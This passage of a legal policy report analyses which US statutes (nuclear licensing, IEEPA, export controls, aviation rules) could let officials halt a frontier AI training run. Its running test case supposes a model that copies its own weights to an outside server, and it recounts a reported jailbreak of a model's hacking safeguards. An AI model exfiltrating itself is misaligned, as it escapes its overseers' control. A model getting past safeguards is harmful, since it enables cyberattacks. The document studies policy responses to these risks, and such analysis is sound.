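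An order to hand over weights might be easier to defend constitutionally. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, while a ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint that the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The practical problem in *Progressive* would remain, because an injunction against one holder of a secret does not stop other holders from disclosing it.

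### The test case under a nuclear-style AI law

Suppose Congress had required licenses for frontier training and large clusters, then copied these provisions with chips and weights in place of uranium. Section 108 would be too slow, because it applies only after Congress declares war or a national emergency, and the weights could be gone within hours. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, and it is unlikely to move faster over one company's training run.

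An immediately effective order would suit the emergency much better. The regulator could suspend the developer's license for both training and internal use, and order the cluster's owner to cut off the developer's access. It would not have to prove a violation, since a model apparently copying itself out is a hazardous condition. Logs of the transfer would probably count as adequate evidence, though a single unexplained alert might not. The deadline should be far shorter than Surry's 48 hours, since a training run can stop at once and doesn't need time to cool as a reactor does. In 48 hours, a one-gigabit connection could carry out a terabyte of weights about 21 times.

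The developer could expect a ruling on its motion in two or three weeks, and the run would stay halted until then. If the alarm proved false, the delay would be costly but survivable. The greater danger to the developer is that the order has no end date. Maine Yankee's shutdown, the shortest of the 1979 shutdowns with a known end date, lasted ten weeks, which is longer than the run in the test case had lasted.

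To secure the checkpoints, officials would invoke the copy of section 186 and find that the case was of extreme importance. They could then take the drives before any hearing. They could also enter and operate the data center, shutting out the developer while keeping other tenants' work running, but they would have to pay the cluster's owner for its use. Before the emergency, the regulator would need to hire people who knew how to run a cluster.

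A power modeled on section 186 would still not reach the copy on the outside server, because that section covers only material that a licensee holds. Nuclear law covers this gap by making unlicensed possession illegal. If an AI statute did the same, officials could ask a court to make the server's host give up the copy, even if the host did not know what it was storing. Congress would also have to decide how much of a model someone must hold for the ban to apply. The NRC's rules set many requirements by the gram, but the size of a partial copy is a poor guide to whether anyone could use it.

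## IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, more than any other emergency law. The Institute for Law & AI noted in 2024 that IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs how such emergencies begin and end. Presidents have used IEEPA to freeze the assets of foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and to forbid Americans to do business with them. Unlike the Defense Production Act, IEEPA expressly lets a president forbid the use of property. But the property must have a foreign connection, and officials know of none in the test case.

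### From a declaration to an order

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1701, the president can use IEEPA's powers only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. A new threat requires a new declaration, but presidents word their declarations broadly and build on them for years. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and President Biden relied on it in 2023 for part of his executive order on AI.

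The president may then act on property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest". Section 1702 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, lets him investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit almost any dealing in that property, including holding, using and moving it. He can demand records and sworn reports. He does not need a judge's approval.

IEEPA has much harsher penalties than the Defense Production Act. The civil penalty is $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violator can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Like the Defense Production Act, IEEPA protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order in good faith.

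IEEPA also has stricter reporting rules. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance". Whenever he uses the powers, he must immediately send Congress a report explaining the threat, what he is doing and why he thinks it necessary. He must then send an update at least every six months.

### Blocking and confiscation

When the government blocks, or freezes, property, the owner keeps title but cannot sell, move or use it without a license, usually from the Treasury Department. Since 2001 the statute has expressly allowed the president to block property during an investigation. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that it suspected of financing terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned its money outright. A federal appeals court refused to lift the freeze, reasoning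 that foreigners had an interest in the money because the charity held it for their benefit.

Confiscation goes further because the government becomes the owner. IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act, had allowed confiscation of foreign property generally since 1941, but Congress left the power out of IEEPA. After September 11, 2001, Congress restored a narrow version of it. The president may confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has suffered an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The property must belong to a foreign person, organization or country that he determines took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power on March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, to take ownership of Iraqi government funds that the United States had already frozen.

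The government could not use IEEPA to confiscate an American developer's chips or weights, even during a war, but it might be able to order their transfer. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's order that American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. By the same reasoning, a president might order a developer to hand its drives to a custodian without the government taking title to them, but only if a foreign party had an interest in their contents.

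### The exemption for information

IEEPA gives the president no authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988, after customs officers seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it extended the exemption to material in any format or medium. The statute's list of covered materials, which is not exhaustive, includes films, photographs, compact disks and news wire feeds.

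President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, failed in 2020 because of the exemption. Trump acted under an emergency he had declared the year before over foreign threats to communications technology. The Commerce Department then listed five kinds of transactions to prohibit. The rules would have barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok from 11:59 p.m. on September 27, and American companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic from November 12.

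TikTok sued on September 18, and Judge Carl Nichols of the federal district court in Washington blocked the app-store ban nine days later, hours before it was due to begin. The government had argued that it was regulating only deals between businesses, not users. In *TikTok Inc. et al v. Trump et al* (2020), Nichols answered that the purpose and effect of the bans was to reduce the number of American users to zero, which made them at least an indirect regulation of the videos and messages those users exchanged across borders. The government also warned that, on this reading, a president could not stop a hostile state from dominating the country's data services. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute.

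Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the November bans on October 30, in a case brought by three people who made their living from TikTok videos. She agreed with Nichols about the exemption, writing that the government's reading ignored Congress's "deliberate insertion of the word 'indirectly'", according to the American Society of International Law's *ASIL Insights* (2021). Her opinion, which accompanies the Department of Justice's *Notice of Appeal* (2020), also rejected the claim that courts could not hear the case. Even if declaring an emergency is a political decision, judges can decide whether the actions taken under it are within the powers Congress granted. In December, Nichols ruled that the Commerce Department had probably also broken the law by failing to consider milder measures, according to the law firm Wiley's *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions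 Loom About the Future*.

President Biden withdrew the TikTok order in 2021. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

No court seems to have decided whether model weights are informational materials, and the Institute for Law & AI considers the question open. A developer would argue that weights are a file of numbers and that the exemption covers "any information" in any format. The government would reply that weights make a computer do something, while the exemption's listed examples are all things that people read, watch or listen to. It could add that the 1994 conference report described the exemption as covering information that the First Amendment protects, and weights may not qualify.

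Treasury rules exclude material "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, and the government could argue that weights from an unfinished training run are not fully created. The developer could answer that a checkpoint is a complete file and must exist before anyone can copy it. Nichols did not decide whether the Treasury's rule deserved deference, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

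The exemption has its own exception, for some exports that the government controls under other laws. This exception could apply to Anthropic's models, which the Commerce Department placed under export controls in June 2026, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. But the exception refers to two sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018, and a court would have to decide whether it now covers controls under the law that replaced them.

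A ban on foreign models might force a court to answer these questions. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that anyone can download their weights, which would make a ban very hard to enforce. If the administration relied on IEEPA, an American company that used Kimi K3 could argue that downloading the weights was importing information.

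### Reaching a domestic training run

The exemption protects only imports and exports, so it would not directly prevent an order to halt a training run in Texas. IEEPA's basic conditions are a bigger obstacle.

The threat must have a substantial foreign source. A model that an American company trains in an American data center is a domestic danger, however grave. A president could still point to foreign spies who might steal the weights, or to a rival country that might use them. Judges are reluctant to question a declaration of emergency, so this argument might survive in court even if it were weak.

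The president would also need a foreign interest in the property he wanted to block, a requirement that is harder to interpret broadly. Many AI developers have foreign investors, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, which has a large stake in OpenAI. But the company owns the weights, not its shareholders. The *Global Relief* ruling would help the government because the court looked past legal ownership to see who benefited, although that case involved a charity that had collected money to spend abroad. A court would probably hesitate to accept a foreign shareholder as enough, because a president could then use IEEPA to control almost any large American corporation.

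The government would have a better argument if a foreign bank had financed a cluster and held a lien on the chips, because the bank would then have a legal interest in the chips themselves. The president might be able to forbid their use under IEEPA even if the bank had nothing to do with the emergency. That authority would depend on how the owner financed its hardware, and the lien would not help the government reach model weights that the bank had no claim on.

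Biden's AI order is a more natural use of the statute. It directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would also have required providers to report transactions that could allow a foreign customer to train a capable model that could be used for cyberattacks.

### *Learning Resources* and the major questions doctrine

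In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The statute does not mention tariffs. The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

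In reading the text, all six justices agreed that the power to regulate something does not normally include the power to tax it, and that when Congress lets a president set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits. The justices split over whether the government also had to meet the stricter test of the major questions doctrine.

Under that doctrine, the government needs clear authorization from Congress to use a very large power, and a merely possible reading of a statute is not enough. The Court assumes that Congress normally makes the most important decisions itself and would not hand one over in a vague phrase. In 2022 the Court used the doctrine to block a vaccination-or-testing rule that covered 84 million workers, although the statute allowed the agency to issue emergency workplace safety standards. In 2023 it blocked President Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion in student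 debt under a law that let officials "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency.

Chief Justice Roberts applied the doctrine to the tariffs, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. He rejected the government's argument that courts should read emergency statutes more generously, and quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine.

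An order to stop an American company's training run would be a domestic measure, so the foreign affairs exception would be much harder to invoke. The three dissenters have applied the doctrine in domestic cases, and some of them might side with Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett on an AI halt. The government could therefore lose even if Kagan's group again refused to use the doctrine.

The government's best reply would be that halting one run is not a major question. At the assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $144 million in computing time, a tiny fraction of the student debt in the 2023 case. But the Court also considers how much power the government is claiming. A president who could stop one run under a general phrase could presumably stop every run in the country, and the government would have to explain why its reading did not go that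 far.

The textual part of the ruling is less of a threat to a halt order under IEEPA. Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven objects in section 1702, which give the president 99 possible actions. These include prohibiting the use of property but not raising revenue. If a foreign party has an interest in the weights or chips, Congress has clearly authorized an order not to use them. Without that interest, the ruling weakens the government's case. In a passage that all six justices in the majority joined, Roberts described the verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A developer training a model in the United States for its own use does not fit that description well.

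The ruling also shows that a new statute should avoid vague grants of power. Roberts noted that when Congress has delegated tariff power, it has named the power and limited it; one law caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days. A statute that allowed an official to "take appropriate measures" against dangerous AI would be open to the same challenge as the tariffs, while one that expressly allowed the official to suspend a training run for a fixed time would be much safer legally. The justices still disagree about how explicit Congress must be. Barrett reads Gorsuch as requiring Congress to address any major power precisely, while she would accept less obvious clues in the rest of the law.

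Winning such a case can take months. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in the spring of 2025, but both decisions were stayed, and the tariffs remained in effect until the Supreme Court ruled. That wait lasted almost nine months, compared with eight weeks for the steel mills. TikTok won much faster, partly because the Commerce Department had announced its bans in advance, so a judge had time to act before they began. The government would give no such notice before an emergency halt to a training run.

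### How emergencies outlast their causes

Congress passed the *National Emergencies Act* (1976) because presidents had left emergencies in force for decades. President Truman's Korean War emergency was still in force. The Act ended the special powers based on those old declarations and set rules for new ones. A president must publish each declaration, send it to Congress and name the laws he intends to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless he publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, and the president must report its cost.

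These limits have proved weak. A president can renew an emergency with a short notice, without new evidence or a vote. The U.S. Code lists the yearly notices, starting in 2004, that extended an emergency over Zimbabwe until President Biden ended it in March 2024, 21 years after it began. The first emergency under IEEPA, which President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran, is still in force.

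The six-monthly review has also become optional. The Act's text suggests a vote every six months, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that the House and Senate treat the provision as a chance to vote quickly if a member introduces a resolution, and hold no vote otherwise.

Congress lost its strongest check on emergency declarations in 1983. Under the original Act, the two houses could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot use such a "legislative veto" to override executive decisions, because the Constitution requires both houses to pass a measure and present it to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency against his wishes now generally takes two-thirds of both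 houses. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him.

National emergencies have accumulated. Casey and Wilhelm (2022) counted 40 in force on April 1, 2022, 37 of them citing IEEPA. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the number of IEEPA emergencies has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s, and faster in the last two decades. Many long emergencies support sanctions that Congress wants to keep, so they are not always abuses. But they show that annual renewal does little to limit an emergency power when the official who renews it wants to keep it. The cost reports would not help much either, since freezing a company's chips could ruin the company while costing the government very little.

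### Requiring Congress to approve

Lawmakers in both parties have proposed reversing the default, so that an emergency would end unless Congress voted to keep it. Under Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, a president could still act at once, but the declaration would lapse after 30 days unless both houses approved it. Congress would also have to approve each annual renewal. Because the emergency would end if Congress did nothing, Congress would not have to pass a resolution that the president could veto, as it must under *Chadha*.

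The House passed a similar reform in December 2021 as part of a larger bill, but the Senate did not take it up. Committees in both chambers approved versions in 2024. None of these measures had become law by February 2026. That month, Roberts described a veto-proof majority in Congress as the only way to restrain a president who used IEEPA as Trump had.

One objection is that Congress might let a necessary emergency lapse because of an unrelated quarrel or a recess, and an adversary could wait for the deadline. Another is that sanctions need to last for years to have any effect, and Congress would have to hold dozens of votes every year to keep them going. Lee's bill addressed the second problem by exempting emergencies that rely only on IEEPA. This would protect sanctions, but it would also exempt most emergencies, including any that a president declared to freeze a developer's weights.

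The objection about sanctions is weak for an AI halt, which would involve one order and one company. A 30-day deadline would have been long enough for OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 but too short for the 1979 reactor reviews, the quickest of which took ten weeks. Congress would therefore sometimes have to vote before investigators had finished. A statute would also have to specify what happened to the weights if Congress did nothing. Returning them automatically could be dangerous, but letting the government keep them would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

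### The test case under IEEPA

As the facts stand, IEEPA gives officials no sound basis for acting. The president could declare an emergency, but without a known foreign party, his powers would not clearly apply to any property.

That could change once officials learned more about the outside server. If a foreign national was renting it from an American hosting company, he would have a property interest in whatever it held, and the president could order the host to freeze the copy and let nobody run it. Neither the Defense Production Act nor the nuclear seizure power authorizes this. The president could act during the investigation, and the host would have legal protection for obeying.

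The president would probably need to declare a new national emergency. The one declared in 2015 concerns malicious cyber activity by people abroad and does not obviously cover a model that copied itself from an American cluster. A president can sign a declaration within hours, so this would not cause much delay.

If the server were in another country, the president could forbid the American developer to send anything more to it. The developer would argue that its weights were information and that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials therefore barred the order. The government would reply that an unfinished model was not yet informational material, and neither side could be confident of winning.

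Even then, officials could not stop the training run, take the developer's checkpoints, or prevent the developer from using the model internally. The foreign renter has an interest in the copy on his server, but not in the original. Officials could not take the chips either, unless the cluster's owner had a foreign lender with a lien on them.

Evidence of foreign espionage would strengthen the case for declaring an emergency, but it would not by itself give the spy a legal interest in the developer's property. Officials would therefore have good reason to look for a foreign investor or lender too, even one with no part in the espionage.

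## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone that evening. The government had never come so close to an emergency shutdown of a frontier model. Officials used export-control law, which governs what Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners. They did not declare an emergency or find a foreign interest in property, both of which IEEPA would have required.

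### From the first letter to the return of access

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

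Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

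Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick let the company supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. He also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

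Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

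### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule is why the order could cover foreign engineers at Anthropic's offices.

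Commerce usually adds an item to its control list by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

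One of the two provisions Lutnick cited is a regulation on the risk that an export will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding that risk, but knows of no precedent for using such a finding to impose a worldwide license requirement.

The other provision, section 4817 of the Act, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The section expressly mentions informing a person that a license is required, which helps the government's case. But Congress also set out an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying these technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, two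 Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications but did not have to approve this order. Kessler was contrasting the letter with a license decision, so he did not really answer the lawmakers' question about emerging technologies.

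Companies have few ways to challenge such an order in court. The Act exempts the department's export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to sue federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials acted outside their powers altogether, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected FedEx's challenge to export rules because the company had not shown that the department plainly departed from the statute.

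Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a litigation-technology company with employees in Canada and one of Anthropic's customers, sued on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and also relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left a judge with little to decide.

### Weights, outputs and remote use

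The order's legality depends largely on what Anthropic would have been exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers, and the use of the running model over the internet.

Export law fits model weights best because they are the technology itself. Sending the file abroad, or giving it to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, is easy to describe as an export. The Biden administration briefly put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in 2025. A control on weights would mainly have affected foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. It would hardly have affected Fable 5's customers, who never receive the weights.

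Some outputs might also be exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and certain hacking tools are controlled, so detailed instructions for running one could qualify. But Lutnick's order named the two models and no particular kind of answer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, from the Harvard Law Review, adds that future answers do not exist yet, and that Commerce has said potential access to technology is not a release of it.

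The legal support is weakest for restricting remote use, which is what the order stopped in practice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that foreigners who use software over the internet are not receiving an export unless they also get the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

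The government could reply that remote use can leak a model's abilities through distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Skilled engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

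On the text alone, the government would probably have lost the argument over remote use. The order might still have survived because court review was limited, and a challenger would have had to show a plain violation, not just a better reading of the text.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration did not publish its evidence, so its account comes mostly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused. A White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as a last resort. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not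 on a phone call. Semafor reported that officials also worried that Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners too closely linked to China.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

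Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

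Anthropic's account is better supported, because it named the models it had tested and outsiders could try to repeat the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company. But the tests showed only that Amazon's demonstration was not especially dangerous. The same technique might have produced something worse against a harder target, and on June 12 officials had mainly Anthropic's assurance that it would not. They may have been right to ask for a fix that Friday, even if shutting down the model was excessive. It is unclear how much time they gave the company to fix the problem.

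### Whether emergency powers invite political abuse

The administration was already fighting Anthropic when it issued the order. After February's dispute over military contracts, it had barred federal agencies and defense contractors from dealing with the company. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the earlier measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's entire justification for them was a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after taking two of the three measures. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

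Lin's decision is strong evidence for a general objection to emergency powers, which is that an official who can act first, on evidence nobody else has seen, can use the same power to punish a critic or protect a friend. But she did not rule on the export order, and retaliation in February does not prove that the June order was retaliatory.

One warning sign is that Commerce reportedly had no plans to send similar letters to other developers. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that it should have been doing so if advanced hacking ability justified the order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, warns of secret favoritism. A president could give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company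 that competes with one his family had invested in.

The power can also work as a threat. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly did not require licenses. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

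Defenders of the June order emphasize national security and speed. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that frontier models are exactly what they are meant to govern. A Commerce spokesman said the department had addressed its concerns in just two weeks. Secrecy also has a practical justification, because publishing the details of a working jailbreak would help attackers use it. But that doesn't justify withholding the details from Congress or from the company that has to fix the flaw.

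Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that a third party found unacceptably risky. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) suggests that Commerce did roughly that, with Amazon as the third party. Amodei had also asked for protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, but the order included none.

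A more persuasive reply to the abuse argument is that refusing to create an emergency power would not prevent abuse. The Center for American Progress concedes that the June order may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. Without such a law, officials in a real emergency will stretch an existing statute that lacks limits designed for AI. A new statute would help less if officials could still use export controls instead, so the FRONTIER Act includes a clause meant to make its own procedure the only one available.

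Foreign governments complained that the order cut off allies as well as adversaries, and European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. The partial authorization did little for them because it covered only US institutions.

### The Atlantic Council's evidentiary bar

The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model. They would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Commerce Department would also publish its criteria in advance, including how it tells a fixable bug from a national-security emergency and how a company can appeal.

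The rule on notifying Congress would have required the government to give the committees its reasoning by June 14. Without it, House members were still asking on June 18 which law Lutnick had used. The 30-day limit would not have mattered, because Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days.

The standard of evidence is probably too high. Nobody publicly identified an attack that used the Fable 5 jailbreak, so even if Sacks was right about the danger, officials would have had to wait for an attack before acting. That may be acceptable for a minor flaw in a popular product, but imminent harm should be enough when a model is copying itself.

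The article also proposes that CAISI evaluate the model and that the export-control bureau be allowed to act only on CAISI's written finding. Separating investigation from enforcement would make it harder for one cabinet secretary to single out a company. But CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, and developers might share less with it if their disclosures could lead to a shutdown. The article therefore recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on information companies volunteer.

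### The NSA's request of December 2026

Officials can also try to stop AI research without issuing an order. In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. It wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). While testing unreleased models, the labs had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

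The labs replied on December 5 in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had promptly reported them to the government, and that finding such flaws early gave defenders time to act. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the labs had restricted access to the research. They also will not publish their methods. These steps partly met the NSA's concern about theft. The labs did not announce a pause, and VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused.

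A government request is fast and needs no legal theory, and a company can negotiate or refuse. But nobody has to report the request to Congress, it has no end date, and a court would have little to review. After the June order, a company also could not be sure it could safely refuse. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several models in what resembles a secret regulatory regime, though he considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

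An order could not legally have covered everything in the request. Export rules already control some technology for defeating encryption, so Commerce could probably have barred the labs from sharing their findings with foreign employees. It could not have used those rules to stop American researchers from continuing the work.

### The test case under export controls

Export law has the same gap in the test case. Commerce could send the developer an "is informed" letter within hours. It would probably rely on the emerging-technology provision, because officials know of no foreign party and would struggle to show a military-intelligence risk. The developer would then need a license to send the weights abroad or release them to foreign nationals. An order limited to weights would have a stronger legal basis than the one Anthropic received.

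But it would not halt the run. Anthropic had to cut off all its users because it could not tell which were foreign. The developer in the test case has only its own staff to sort, and it presumably knows their nationalities. It could lock out the foreign engineers while the Americans continued the training run and the internal use. This might even make matters worse if some of the locked-out engineers were best able to find out how the model got out.

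The threat of penalties might achieve more than the order's terms. The government can generally impose civil penalties for an illegal export without proving intent. If the outside server is in another country, each further copy could count as a separate violation. A cautious company would stop the run until it was sure the model could not send anything more. The developer might argue that it exported nothing because no employee sent the file, and no court appears to have decided that question. The developer has already refused to stop, so it might take the risk.

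Export officers can detain and seize controlled items, mainly to prevent illegal shipments. They could probably take a drive full of weights from someone boarding an international flight. They would have a much weaker claim to checkpoints and chips that their owners meant to keep in an American data center. If an American had rented the outside server from an American host, the copy there would be out of reach too, unless someone tried to send it abroad or give a foreign national access.

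## Emergency orders in aviation, mining, electricity and banking

The Commerce Department had to stretch a trade law to take Anthropic's models offline. By contrast, Congress gave the agencies that oversee aircraft, mines, the electricity grid and banks emergency powers written for those industries, and officials have used them for decades. In each industry, an official can act first and face review afterwards.

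### Grounding pilots and aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, airlines and repair shops need to work. A holder who appeals to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, normally keeps the certificate until the board decides, but loses it immediately if the FAA declares an emergency.

The holder then has 48 hours to ask the board to review the FAA's claim of an emergency, and the board has five days to answer. An appeal against the order itself is due within ten days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. The U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* gives the board 60 days from that appeal to reach a final decision, after which the holder can go to court.

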